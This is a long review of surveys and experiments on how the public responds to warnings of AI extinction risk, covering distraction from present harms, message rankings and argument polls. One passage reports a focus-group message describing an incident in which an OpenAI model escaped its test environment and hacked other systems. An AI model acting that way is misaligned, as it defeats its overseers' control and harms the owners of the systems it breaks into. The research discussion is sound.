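The 2022 and April 2023 figures come from answers people gave in the two studies before they saw a warning. According to the Observatory, the two latest surveys each sampled 300 Prolific users. The increase between them has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 3 to 17 points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it. The Observatory suggests that faster progress in AI and heavy media coverage of rogue AI over the summer may have contributed.

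The percentages are less reliable as estimates for the whole American public. In his post on the December 2025 survey, Otto calls the method rough and says some participants did not take every question seriously. In the summer of 2024, Rethink Priorities surveyed a larger sample of 1,452 British adults, weighted it to match the population, and estimated that 9% of British adults would name AI without a prompt. In a 2023 YouGov poll that included AI in a list of possible threats, about 17% chose it. Rethink Priorities speculates that some people find the idea plausible only once someone mentions it, while others think of it but worry about looking silly. Either could help explain why so many participants in the Observatory's studies added AI to their lists after a single news item.

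Asking for a probability has problems too. In the discussion under Existential Risk Observatory's *24% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk*, the author says that many participants gave a number, sometimes a high one, even if they did not see AI as an extinction risk. That may be why the average p(doom) in the first study was already 13.5% when so few people had named AI.

PauseAI, which campaigns for a pause, reports in its list *Polls and surveys* that American support for a government-mandated pause rose from 56% to 66% in the Observatory's surveys. The 56% may include people who answered maybe, since it matches the share who answered yes or maybe before seeing a warning in April 2023, when only 22% said yes.

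Larger polls also find that many Americans now take the possibility of human extinction from AI seriously. In a survey of 3,008 registered voters in late May and early June 2026, 27% said AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*).

If researchers repeated the first study with Americans at the latest level of awareness, about 17 of 50 participants would name AI before seeing the warning, instead of three or four. Fewer people could then add AI after seeing it, so the same warning might appear less effective. More people could also move AI down or drop it, but the original coding rule would hide those changes.

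## Randomized headline experiments on whether extinction warnings crowd out present harms

The campaigners asked about extinction and a pause in AI development, so their studies could not show whether extinction warnings make people less worried about harms that AI already causes. Hoes and Gilardi tested this in three experiments in 2024, published in April 2025 in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. Unlike the campaigners, they included a control group, which saw no headlines.

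People who read extinction headlines rated AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe. Their concern about present harms did not consistently fall, although in one of the three experiments they rated those harms as less serious than people who had read nothing did.

### What participants read

| | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date in 2024 | February 1 | May 21 | June 13 |
| Participants | 3,000 in the US | 1,500 in the US, 1,500 in the UK | 4,800 in the US |
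| Preregistered hypotheses | 18 | 27 | 24 |
| Main ratings | Capability | Likelihood and impact | All three |

The researchers recruited all participants through Prolific, balanced the samples for gender and political ideology, and let no one take part more than once. In each study, the three groups that saw headlines (on existential threats, immediate dangers or AI's benefits) read five each, with a short lead text under every headline.

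Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times. They wanted the groups to differ only in what the headlines were about, and a mix of tabloid and broadsheet headlines would also have differed in tone and political slant. However, participants did not see the original wording of the warnings, and the sober rewrites may have alarmed them less than the originals would have.

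### What participants were asked

Participants in Study 1 rated how likely they thought it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" a given problem. This wording combines two questions, so someone who believes that AI could destroy humanity but almost certainly won't has no obvious way to answer.

Hoes and Gilardi also suspected that the question mixed up how likely a problem is with how bad it would be. In Study 2 they therefore asked separately how likely an outcome was in the next ten years and how significant its impact would be if it happened. In Study 3 they measured capability, likelihood and impact, with capability rated on both the original scale of 1 to 5 and a new scale of 1 to 10.

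In the first two studies, each person rated one randomly chosen statement about existential risks, one about immediate risks and one about benefits. In Study 3, everyone rated all the statements. In a statistical analysis of which answers tended to go together, ratings of existential and immediate risks formed separate clusters, so people were not just expressing a general dislike of AI.

None of these questions measures p(doom). The likelihood rating comes closest, but it is a score rather than a probability, and it covers only the next ten years, so a person who expects a catastrophe in the 2040s could truthfully answer 1.

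### Effects of the extinction headlines

The table shows how people who read the extinction headlines differed from people who read nothing. P values shown as 0.00 are below 0.005. The adjusted P values account for the number of tests. The last column gives rough intervals calculated from each effect and its unadjusted P value.

| Rating | Study and scale | Effect | P | Adjusted P | Rough 95% interval |
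|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Existential risks** | | | | | |
| Capability | Study 1, 1 to 5 | +0.28 | 0.00 | 0.00 | above zero |
| Capability | Study 3, 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.00 | 0.01 | above zero |
| Capability | Study 3, 1 to 10 | +0.31 | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.01 to 0.61 |
| **Immediate risks** | | | | | |
| Capability | Study 1, 1 to 5 | +0.18 | 0.00 | 0.00 | above zero |
| Capability | Study 3, 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.02 to 0.22 |
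| Capability | Study 3, 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.27 | 0.56 | −0.11 to 0.39 |
| Likelihood | Study 2, 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.03 | 0.37 | 0.03 to 0.69 |
| Likelihood | Study 3, 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.59 | 0.71 | −0.18 to 0.32 |
| Impact | Study 2, 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.00 | 0.051 | below zero |
| Impact | Study 3, 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.45 | 0.67 | −0.18 to 0.40 |

The headlines clearly raised ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe, and the result was replicated in a second sample four months later. The effect was modest, since a rise of 0.25 is about 6% of the range of a 1-to-5 scale. On the longer scale in the same study, the rise was only about 3% of the range and was not significant after correction for multiple tests.

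The article reports numerical effects on existential risk only for the capability question, the most ambiguous of the three. So the experiments establish that five headlines make people more willing to say AI will or could cause extinction, but not that they make people think extinction is more likely.

Ratings of AI's capability to cause present harms also rose, the opposite of what the distraction hypothesis predicts, but only the rise in Study 1 was still significant after the correction. The LessWrong post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* says the results show that extinction headlines clearly increase concern about immediate risks. That claim is too strong for Study 3, where the rise was small and could be due to chance.

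The best evidence for distraction is the impact rating in Study 2. People who had just read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower than people who had read nothing. This drop is about 5% of the scale, as large as the rise in capability in Study 1. It may be a contrast effect, since losing a job may seem like a smaller problem next to human extinction.

This drop did not reappear in Study 3, where the estimate was slightly positive. That is a better reason to doubt it than its adjusted P value of 0.051, which just misses the conventional cutoff of 0.05 but is practically the same evidence as 0.049.

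The two estimates are 0.53 points apart. If the headlines had the same true effect in both studies, chance would produce a gap that large only about 1% of the time, although this is the most striking of several possible comparisons. Differences between the studies may explain the gap. Half the people in Study 2 were British and nobody in Study 3 was, and people in Study 2 rated one statement of each kind instead of the full set. Hoes and Gilardi archived their data publicly, so anyone could check whether nationality matters by analyzing the Americans in Study 2 separately.

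In an average of the two studies that gives more weight to the more precise one, the perceived impact of present harms falls by roughly 0.15 points (interval about −0.4 to 0.1), and their perceived likelihood rises by roughly 0.2 points (interval about 0 to 0.4). People may have come to see present harms as slightly less serious and slightly more likely, or neither view may have changed.

The article's title says that extinction narratives "do not distract" from immediate harms. Its results section makes the more cautious claim that the researchers found no consistent evidence of systematic distraction, which fits the numbers better.

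### Which risks people rated higher

People in Study 3 rated existential risks lower than immediate risks for both capability and likelihood, whichever headlines they had read. In the University of Zurich's press release about the experiments, *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Gilardi said people were much more worried about present risks than potential future catastrophes.

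The LessWrong post objects that a lower likelihood rating doesn't mean less concern, because present harms are already happening and extinction is not. Someone can reasonably think extinction is unlikely and still worry about it more than about bias in hiring software.

The impact ratings don't settle this. On average, people rated the impact of existential risks about the same as the impact of immediate risks, which is surprising if they took the question literally. The scale may partly explain this, since someone who rates mass job losses 8 out of 10 has only two points left to show how much worse extinction would be.

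### The smallest effect the experiments could detect

A result near zero is reassuring only if the study was large enough to detect an effect that matters. The standard error of the difference between two groups' averages is the amount by which chance typically throws that difference off. For two groups of n people each, it equals the standard deviation multiplied by √(2/n).

Study 3 had 4,800 participants, or about 1,200 in each group if the groups were equal. The standard error is then √(2/1,200), or about 0.041 standard deviations. An estimate has to be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero to be significant at the 5% level. For this to happen in 80% of studies, the true effect has to be another 0.84 standard errors further out:

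(1.96 + 0.84) × √(2/1,200) ≈ 0.11 standard deviations

Studies 1 and 2 had about 750 people in each group, so the smallest effect they could detect in a single test was about 0.14 standard deviations. If the researchers had used the strictest common correction for multiple tests, which divides the 5% cutoff by the number of hypotheses, the smallest detectable effect in Study 3 would have been about 0.16 standard deviations.

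If answers on the 1-to-10 scale had a standard deviation of 2.5, an effect of 0.11 standard deviations would be a little under 0.3 points. The published results suggest that Study 3 was less precise than this. For impact, the estimate of 0.11 points had a P value of 0.45, which puts it about 0.76 standard errors from zero. One standard error was therefore about 0.15 points, and the smallest detectable effect was about 0.4 points. The same calculation for likelihood gives just under 0.4 points. Either the answers were very spread out or some comparisons used fewer than 1,200 people per group.

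Study 3 was therefore just large enough to have about an 80% chance of a statistically significant result if the true drop were 0.42 points, as measured in Study 2. If the true drop were 0.2 points, the chance would have been only a little over 25%.

The Study 3 intervals for the likelihood and impact of present harms include drops of up to about 0.2 points, equivalent to one person in five lowering their rating by one point and nobody else changing theirs. The capability results are stronger evidence against distraction. If worry about extinction simply replaced worry about present harms, the 0.25-point rise in the first should have come with a similar fall in the second. The interval for present harms on the same scale runs from a rise of 0.02 to a rise of 0.22, which rules out such a fall.

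### The finite pool of worry

The distraction hypothesis resembles an older idea from research on environmental attitudes. In the 1990s, the psychologist Elke Weber proposed that people have a "finite pool of worry", so when one threat worries them more, others worry them less. After the 2008 recession, researchers in Britain and the United States found some support for this idea, as people with new economic worries became more doubtful about climate change.

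The COVID-19 pandemic was a much harsher test of whether one worry crowds out another. Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19 on UK climate change*, surveyed the same 1,858 British residents in April 2019 and June 2020. Three of the four measures of climate change's perceived seriousness did not change significantly. The fourth, its seriousness for respondents and their families, fell by 0.10 on a five-point scale. After three months of lockdown, 55% thought climate change was a bigger threat to the world than COVID-19, while 33% thought the opposite.

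In this before-and-after study, climate protests and the Australian wildfires may have raised concern between the two surveys, and the pandemic may have lowered it. Evensen and colleagues doubt that these events explain much, partly because people who had heard about them changed their views no differently from those who hadn't.

People did say less about climate change. The word "climate" appeared in 0.145% of British tweets in the year before the pandemic took hold and 0.064% in the months after. In *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry*, Sisco, Constantino, Weber and colleagues (2023) also found that as worry about COVID-19 rose in the United States, Italy and China, attention to climate change fell but worry about it did not. They suggest that people may have a finite pool of attention, but that there is little evidence for a finite pool of worry.

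Research on social media gives the original idea more support. *COVID-19, climate change, and the finite pool of worry* links higher COVID-19 case and death counts to changes in climate discussion on Twitter, and describes this pattern as consistent with the hypothesis. *Finite pool of worry and emotions in climate change tweets during COVID-19* (2025) analyzed nearly 24 million tweets about climate change and found less fear and anxiety in them when the pandemic surged. The link was strongest in 2020 and weakened over the next two years. But people who post about climate change are not typical of the public, and they may stop expressing a worry they still have.

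Some people may worry more about one threat because of another. Błaszczyk and Dyczek (2025), in *Beyond the finite pool of worry*, analyzed a telephone survey of 2,014 Ukrainians from the autumn of 2023. Of those who said the war had completely changed their lives, 56% were highly worried about extreme weather linked to climate change, compared with 44% of those whom the war had affected least. The figure for people in between was 40%, so worry did not rise steadily with the war's effect on people's lives. The survey cannot show that the war caused the difference, because people who feel threats keenly may give high answers to both questions.

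Two experiments on how other crises affect environmental attitudes had different results. In *Environmental preferences and COVID 19* (2023), Berazneva and colleagues gave young Americans information about the pandemic's health and economic effects in their states and found that it did not crowd out their environmental concerns. But Błaszczyk and Dyczek cite a large European experiment in which mentioning COVID-19 or Russian military aggression reduced support for climate policies, compared with a message about climate alone. People may stay worried about a problem while becoming less willing to support policies that address it.

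AI is also a special case, because extinction and present harms come from the same technology. A warning that AI could escape human control might well make people trust it less in hiring or policing, whereas a warning about a pandemic gives them no new reason to worry about the climate. The rise in capability ratings for present harms would fit this explanation. If people have a finite pool of worry, AI extinction warnings might instead displace concern about crime or the climate. Hoes and Gilardi measured how important people considered other societal issues, but the main article doesn't include those results.

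### Objections to the experiments

Five headlines contain much less reasoning than an essay or a debate, so the experiments provide little evidence about how people respond to a full extinction argument. They are better suited to testing the original complaint, which was largely about alarming media coverage, and many people see only the headline of a news story. A more serious problem is that nobody knows whether reading five headlines in one sitting has the same effect as seeing them over a year.

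Another objection is that the control group read nothing. Suppose reading any AI news raises concern about present harms by 0.3 points, because it reminds people that the technology exists, while reading about extinction in particular lowers it by 0.3. The comparison would then show no effect, even though the warnings did distract people from present harms. Comparing them with the group that read about AI's benefits is a partial check, since that group also read AI news, but headlines about benefits may themselves lower concern.

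Neutral news about AI would be a better comparison. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) used this approach in a survey of AI experts, randomly assigning each of them a passage by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, the technologist Bill Joy or the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, or a WIRED article about blocking malicious uses of AI. The article doesn't mention existential risk, so the experts who read it were also thinking about AI, but not prompted to consider extinction. The risk passages still differ in several ways at once. For example, Joy's is mostly about other technologies, while Aschenbrenner's is a vivid scenario set in the near future.

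Hoes and Gilardi measured concern in the same session as the headlines, so they would have missed any delayed effect. They also asked about present harms directly. That question would remind someone whose attention had drifted from biased software, who could then report as much concern about it as before. The climate research suggests that attention is what shifts, and ratings measure attention poorly. An open question such as "What worries you most about AI?", asked a week later, would be a better test.

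Ratings also let people score every risk as serious, while a ranking forces them to put some risks above others. Participants in Studies 1 and 2 ranked the risks by impact, and those in Study 2 also ranked them by likelihood, but the article concentrates on ratings. If the extinction headlines pushed present harms down the rankings, that would be closer to what critics mean by distraction than a change in average ratings.

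The experiments are also getting old. Far more Americans now name AI as a possible cause of extinction than did in early 2024. Headlines that were new to many readers in 2024 may now repeat what they have already heard, so their effects on both kinds of concern could be smaller.

### Effects in the other direction, petitions and policy

Headlines about present harms might also distract people from extinction. A commenter on the LessWrong post pointed out that the article's conclusion covers only whether extinction warnings distract from present harms, and that there is no strong reason to expect the same result in the other direction. The experiments' design allows both comparisons. The article charts how all four groups in Study 3 rated existential risks, but it does not state what effect present-harm headlines had on those ratings.

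*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and favors the kind that leads with jobs. If stories about job losses made people less worried about extinction, groups that want to warn about extinction would weaken their own warnings by using such messages.

Hoes and Gilardi measured 19 outcomes. Some are closer to action than a rating is, including support for a petition on responsible AI development, willingness to sign one, and, in Study 2, support for AI policies. The main text doesn't report effects on any of these. They would be worth analyzing, given the European evidence that a competing crisis can reduce support for climate policy, and given the vaccine research in which people accepted a correction but became less willing to vaccinate.

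### Distraction in institutions

Many critics worry more about institutions, which a survey of the public cannot test. The philosophical review *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) summarizes philosopher David Thorstad's view that politicians, like technology companies, use talk of existential risk to distract from their own failures over present harms.

According to *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), the headline experiments also leave questions about funding and expertise unanswered. The paper discusses the experiments alongside work by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible.

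Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist who has often criticized AI hype, responded to the article by saying he had been "wrong about the distraction argument". He said he had changed his mind more than a year earlier, so the experiments were not what persuaded him. He also distinguished individuals' opinions from the coalitions that lobby for policy, and thought the coalitions had not been distracted either. As evidence, he said that campaigners on safety and on ethics had often benefited from each other's work since President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, despite being reluctant to cooperate.

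The LessWrong post agrees that the two causes rarely conflict but allows for exceptions, such as when someone with a fixed budget has to choose between them. It also claims that work on present harms has hurt the extinction cause in Washington, where hostility to AI "ethics" has made officials less willing to hear about extinction. Both accounts rely on the writers' impressions of politics, not on a systematic comparison.

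Critics still make the institutional charge. *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, 2026), written for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, compares AI companies with the tobacco companies of the 1950s. Kayser-Bril argues that cigarette makers held off regulation by calling for more research, while AI companies flood public debate with potential future risks.

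To test this charge, researchers would need to track news stories, research grants and bills about present harms over several years and see whether they declined as extinction warnings became more common, much as the climate researchers counted tweets. Even then, the effect of the warnings would be hard to isolate, because AI products were spreading and causing new harms over the same years.

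## Message rankings and stated reasons for rejecting the extinction claim

In an October 2025 study, Americans who compared short messages about AI ranked extinction below jobs, children and three other themes. In a study from the summer of 2023, many Americans who explained why they disagreed with the Center for AI Safety's statement said that other problems mattered more. Neither study can show whether extinction warnings put people off or changed their concern because, unlike the Zurich headline experiments, neither included a group that read nothing.

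### The Seismic message test

Trippenbach and colleagues wanted to know which messages would make people most likely to act on AI, for example by signing a petition or contacting their local representative. They surveyed 1,063 Americans through five online panels on October 20 and 21, 2025, and weighted the answers by gender, age, region, education and 2024 presidential vote. The Seismic Foundation, the campaign agency Blue State and the think tank Centre for Future Generations produced the study.

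The researchers wrote 18 messages of similar length, three on each of six themes. Each respondent answered 15 questions. Each question showed four randomly chosen messages, and the respondent picked the most and least compelling.

| Theme | Overall result | Where it did comparatively well |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs | Highest | People aged 65 and over |
| Children | High, with little difference between the three messages | People aged 65 and over, women, people without children |
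| Weapons of mass destruction | Modest | Trump voters, the oldest respondents |
| Mental health | Low, largely because of one message | People aged 35 to 44 |
| Inequality | Low | People aged 25 to 34 |
| Existential risk | Lowest | People aged 18 to 24 |

Existential risk came last or second-last in most groups, but fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24. The researchers' abstract is more sweeping, calling it the lowest-performing theme "across all demographics".

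The mental-health result shows how much a theme's score can depend on one sentence. One of its three messages read, "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore." Respondents disliked it enough to pull down the theme's average. Without it, mental health would have scored about zero, because respondents picked the other two messages as best about as often as they picked them as worst.

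### How maximum difference scaling works

The method is called maximum difference scaling, or MaxDiff. Like any ranking, it prevents people from giving every item a high score.

Someone who sees messages A, B, C and D and picks A as best and D as worst has shown that they prefer A to the other three, and B and C to D. This one answer gives their preference in five of the six possible pairs, leaving only the order of B and C unknown.

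The simplest way to score a message is to subtract the number of times people picked it as worst from the number of times they picked it as best, then divide by the number of times it appeared. The 1,063 respondents answered 15,945 questions, so each message appeared about 3,500 times. A message picked as best 700 times and as worst 1,100 times would score −400 out of 3,500, or about −11%. A theme's score is the average for its three messages.

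Every question produces one "best" and one "worst" choice, so the scores always balance out at zero. If some messages score above zero, others must score below it.

| Message | Picked as best | Picked as worst | Score | Change in petition signing if all four messages work | Change if all four backfire |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs | 40 | 10 | +30 | +12 points | −1 point |
| Children | 30 | 15 | +15 | +10 points | −3 points |
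| Weapons | 20 | 30 | −10 | +9 points | −4 points |
| Extinction | 10 | 45 | −35 | +8 points | −5 points |

The last two columns show two possible results of giving each message to a separate group of people and comparing them with a group that read nothing. The extinction message makes people more willing to sign in one result and less willing in the other. The MaxDiff scores are the same in both because respondents only say which messages they prefer.

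The scores also depend on which other messages are in the test. If the researchers had replaced the jobs messages with three very weak ones, the existential risk messages would probably have scored higher with the same wording.

### Whether last place means ineffective

Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that existential risk "is not an effective theme for engaging the public". Their test supports the narrower claim that these three messages about existential risk were less compelling to Americans than most of the other 15. It does not show whether the messages raised or lowered concern, or by how much.

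Sampling error is a minor problem. With about 3,500 appearances per message, it would be roughly 2 to 4 percentage points either way in a message's score, before allowing for the weighting. The choice of wording matters more, because three sentences are a small sample of the ways to warn about extinction. The researchers list the limited number of messages as a weakness.

People can also misjudge what influences them. The death-penalty replication suggests that a respondent might call an extinction message the least compelling of four and still be a little more worried after reading it.

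Studies that ask about concern directly give more favorable results for extinction messages, though the evidence is weak. Wilson reports that after reading a three-minute explainer on superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), 52% of participants in his pilot study said they were moderately or much more concerned about catastrophic risks, and 56% said they were moderately or much more supportive of federal regulation. These self-reports have the problems already described, but they show that a message could rank poorly even if many readers say it affected them.

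The two approaches may also lead to different advice about style. In the MaxDiff test, plain statements of risk worked better than emotional stories for messages about jobs and children. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid*, a post about a study that measured readers' concern after stories about AI, recommends vivid stories, particularly ones that show the risks through individual people. Both results could be right, because a full story gives readers more to imagine than a one-sentence message.

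Forcing people to choose can also make small differences in concern look large. The website Clearer Thinking had people rate 16 concerns about AI. Misinformation, scams and authoritarian control rated highest, but most of the others had similar ratings. If the same people had to pick the most and least worrying of those similarly rated concerns, the results would still produce a ranking, even though the differences were small.

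### The untested psychological explanations

Trippenbach and colleagues offer three reasons why extinction messages might fail: people avoid thinking about death, they underestimate how fast something grows when it keeps doubling (as AI capabilities might), and they pay less attention to dangers unconnected to their own lives. All three ideas come from research on other subjects, and the researchers acknowledge having no direct experimental evidence that any of them applies to AI.

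The researchers' own results only partly fit these explanations. If reminders of death drove people away, messages about weapons of mass destruction should have done badly too, but they scored higher than messages about inequality and mental health. The researchers attributed this to worries about global security at the time. The children theme also brought death to mind, as focus group participants repeatedly mentioned Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine, two teenagers whose suicides had led to news coverage about chatbots.

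The idea that people need a personal connection has a similar problem, since people without children ranked the children theme second. They may have been thinking of nieces, nephews or pupils, or may care about children in general. Misjudging growth could make extinction seem remote, but it should also lead people to underestimate future job losses.

A simpler possibility is that respondents thought extinction was less likely than the other harms, or further away. The researchers could have checked this by asking respondents how likely they thought extinction was, then comparing the choices of those who gave low and high estimates.

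### The case for ranking messages

Campaigners may find the ranking more useful than a measure of concern, because a petition or speech can lead with only one message. Even if messages about extinction and jobs both make people more worried, a campaigner still wants to lead with the better one.

Trippenbach and colleagues also argue that politicians have little reason to act on concern about AI because voters rarely bring it up. Many people tell pollsters they are concerned, but AI ranks low among their priorities. The researchers use Google searches as a rough measure of public attention. Searches for "AI extinction" peaked in late May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety published its statement. The international AI summit at Bletchley Park that November had little effect on them. A smaller rise in August 2025 coincided with a much larger surge in searches for "AI suicide".

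They hope that public pressure over jobs and children will lead to laws that also reduce catastrophic risk, such as mandatory safety testing before release, independent audits and liability rules. They draw on the example of environmental policy, where separate worries about air quality, biodiversity and energy gradually became one political cause. They concede that this might not happen with AI, and that a campaign about children might produce only parental controls on chatbots.

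This is a reasonable case for measuring preferences, but the most popular message may not mobilize the most people, because a movement can grow from a small number of committed supporters. Suppose 30% of people pick one message as best and 45% pick it as worst, while 5% pick another as best and 20% pick it as worst. Both score −15, but the first has six times as many enthusiasts and might attract more volunteers. To find out whether existential risk has such a following, researchers would need to look at how often people picked it as best, as well as its final score.

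The winning theme, jobs, may not mobilize people either. In the focus groups, people cared deeply about their jobs but rarely connected the threat to political action, and often saw retraining as their own responsibility. An experiment could test this by randomly assigning people to read one message or none, then offering everyone the same petition and counting signatures.

A campaign can also combine themes. In July and August 2026, the research firm Engagious ran focus groups with conservative and liberal men and women to test messages about AI risk. According to Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), the most compelling case for safety rules began with current problems such as jobs, data centers and harm to children. It then described an incident in which an OpenAI model escaped its test environment and hacked other systems, before turning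 to future catastrophes. These tests also measured reactions to messages, not changes in concern, but they suggest that people may accept a warning about the distant future more easily after hearing more familiar examples.

The team that ran the MaxDiff test has a practical interest in its result. Seismic's press release for an earlier survey, *On the Razor's Edge*, presented the public as ready for civic action on AI, and the Centre for Future Generations lists advocates among its staff. They don't seem hostile to extinction concerns, since they want the resulting laws to also reduce catastrophic risks. But Seismic's earlier research had already suggested that jobs and relationships are the themes that engage people, and the team presents the MaxDiff test as validating that view. The test would be worth repeating with extinction messages written by campaigners who believe in them.

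Other campaigners are already using Seismic's message testing. *Messages, frames and messengers*, a forum post, treats it as a first guide and proposes an organization that would turn audience research into free advice on how to talk about AI.

### Why people rejected the statement

MaxDiff shows which message people like least but not why. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, published in August 2023, examines the reasons people gave for rejecting the Center for AI Safety's (CAIS) extinction warning. The organization's earlier survey had found that 59% of Americans agreed with the statement and 26% disagreed. For the follow-up, the researchers recruited 1,101 new American participants through Prolific, asked each whether they agreed with the statement and why, and sorted the comments of the 342 who disagreed into themes. A comment could count towards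 more than one theme.

| Reason for disagreeing | Share of the 342 |
|---|---|
| Other priorities matter more | 36% |
| AI will not cause extinction | 23.4% |
| AI is not a threat yet | 21.6% |
| Humans will control AI | 8.8% |
| AI has benefits | 8.8% |
| AI is not capable of it, for example because it is not sentient | 5.0% |
| The idea is science fiction | 2.9% |
| AI has no physical body | 0.6% |

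The 36% represents about 123 people, or 11% of everyone surveyed. The researchers did not weight this sample to match the American public.

Many of the 123 were responding to the wording of the statement, which places AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. "It's not nuclear war bad," one person wrote. Others brought up climate change, which the statement doesn't mention. Some who denied that AI would cause extinction still said that it needed careful monitoring or that governments might misuse it.

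People who said AI was not yet a threat often treated this as reason enough not to worry now. One had written a research paper in 1984 about how AI would destroy humanity and pointed out that everyone was still here 39 years later. Another couldn't get Siri, Apple's voice assistant, to take dictation reliably. This reason is probably more outdated than the others, because AI systems can do far more now than in 2023.

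Younger people who disagreed were more likely than older ones to say that other priorities mattered more (43.3% to 27.8%). The difference (p = 0.0027) would remain significant after a strict correction for as many as 18 tests, but Rethink Priorities advises confirming it in a larger sample because the researchers had not predicted it. The result is compatible with existential risk's better ranking among people aged 18 to 24 in the MaxDiff test. Young people might find extinction messages more compelling than older people do, while the young people who reject them are more likely to be thinking of climate change.

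These comments also show which counterarguments people have in mind before a researcher gives them any. Telling people that AI is not yet dangerous may have little effect if they already think so, while an unfamiliar rebuttal might have more.

### Whether comparisons with other threats backfire

Rethink Priorities suggests that comparing AI with other major threats "might provoke backlash", perhaps because people feel strongly about the other causes or find the comparison hard to believe. But the researchers say their data do not establish that this is happening, since someone can reject the comparison without becoming less worried about AI.

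A person whose p(doom) rises from 2% to 5% after reading the statement might still think nuclear war is a much greater danger, disagree with the statement and explain that other priorities matter more. Their comment would look the same if their p(doom) had fallen from 5% to 2%.

The reasons people give may not be why they answered as they did. Rethink Priorities warns that respondents may come up with reasons afterwards, or may have several objections and mention only one. The statement also brings up the most common objection by naming two other threats. If it had said only that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, some of the same people might have disagreed for another reason.

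To test the suggestion, researchers would need to randomly assign people to read the statement with the comparison, the statement without it, or nothing. Suppose the average p(doom) afterwards followed one of these two patterns.

| What people read | The comparison weakens the message | The statement backfires |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30 | 30 |
| The statement without the comparison | 36 | 36 |
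| The statement with the comparison | 33 | 27 |

The comparison weakens the statement in both cases, so a campaigner would be right to drop it. Only in the second case does the full statement leave people less worried than if they had read nothing. The researchers would also need to ask about support for regulation, which p(doom) does not measure.

Trippenbach and colleagues similarly worry that a popular movement focused on catastrophic risks might be "counterproductive". This is partly a prediction about politics, such as how opponents of regulation would respond, and their message test provides no evidence about that. Neither study provides evidence that extinction messages backfire, but neither can rule it out. Younger respondents who care strongly about climate change may be the most likely to show such an effect, so an experiment should measure that concern before participants read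 the warning.

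## Arguments shown with and without counterarguments

In four small polls from 2024, Americans estimated p(doom) before and after reading an argument about AI risk. Among those who also saw counterarguments, three times as many people lowered their estimate as raised it. In a larger poll without counterarguments, slightly more people raised their estimate than lowered it. This comparison is the most direct evidence so far on how rebuttals affect the public's p(doom), but the researchers did not randomize who saw the counterarguments.

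### How the polls worked

Katja Grace and Nathan Young ran the polls for AI Impacts, a research group that also surveys AI researchers. They had written a list of arguments for extinction risk and wondered whether the ones they found weakest would also fail to persuade the public. They recruited about 570 Americans through Positly, a service that finds participants for online studies, and 500 of them took part in the largest poll. Their write-up, *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, came out in September 2024. Grace calls the project "small and scrappy" and says it involved no careful analysis or error checking.

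Participants first said how likely they thought it was that very advanced AI, if humanity develops it, would cause humanity to go extinct or "be substantially disempowered" (the p(doom) question). They then read one of ten arguments or a control text about music. They said whether they understood the text and what they thought of it, rated how compelling it was from 1 to 5, and answered the p(doom) question again.

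Respondents gave their estimates by typing a number, moving a slider or pressing a button for a range such as 5–25%. The average estimate was 24% and the median 11%, so a minority of high answers pulled up the average.

### The arguments and their counterarguments

The table summarizes the ten arguments and one counterargument to each, as they appear in AI Impacts' *List of arguments that AI poses an existential risk*. The last column groups the arguments by how much they raised p(doom).

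| Argument | What it claims | One listed counterargument | Rise in p(doom) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human non-alignment | AI may give some people the power to create a future that others find catastrophic | Human values may be fairly similar | Top three |
| Catastrophic tools | AI will speed up the invention of other dangerous technologies and widen access to them | Technologies that could cause extinction may not be feasible soon | Top three |
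| Speed | Events will move too fast for people to make meaningful choices | AI may also help people take part in decisions faster | Top three |
| Second species | Humans dominate other animals through superior abilities, and AI will surpass humans | Intelligence doesn't generally lead to dominance among animals | Middle |
| Competent non-aligned agents | Highly capable AI systems will pursue goals that conflict with human welfare | AI may not tend to have harmful goals | Middle |
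| Inferiority | People will hand most decisions to AI because it makes them better | Using far superior software has not generally disempowered people | Middle |
| Powerful black boxes | Developers don't understand how AI systems work inside, so powerful ones may do great unintended harm | People have long used biological products without fully understanding them | Near the bottom |
| Multi-agent dynamics | AI will intensify competition, which can leave everyone worse off | AI's effect on competition is unclear | Near the bottom |
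| Large impacts | AI will have large impacts, and large impacts raise the chance of large risks | Electricity has large impacts too | Near the bottom |
| Expert opinion | Experts often give a substantial chance, such as 5%, of extinction or a similar loss of power | Experts have not shown that they can forecast so far ahead | Lowest |

Each argument has between one and three counterarguments, most of them a sentence or two long. One reply to the second-species argument is that elephants are much more intelligent than beetles, yet "it is not clear that elephants have dominated beetles". The relative length of the two sides varies a lot. For example, the large-impacts argument is a little over 20 words long, while the case against it is about 100.

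On the forum LessWrong, where a version of the list appeared as *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*, one reader called the counterarguments "consistently bad" and suggested that Grace and Young had not talked to good critics. The reader offered a stronger one, that AI models learn from human writing and already understand human motives in a sophisticated way, so giving them goals compatible with human welfare may be easier than it once seemed. Another reader objected to the counterargument that corporations are highly competent, as AI systems are, but do not threaten human survival. It seemed obvious to this reader that some corporations would threaten it if nobody kept them in check. People who share that view may take the comparison as further reason to worry about AI.

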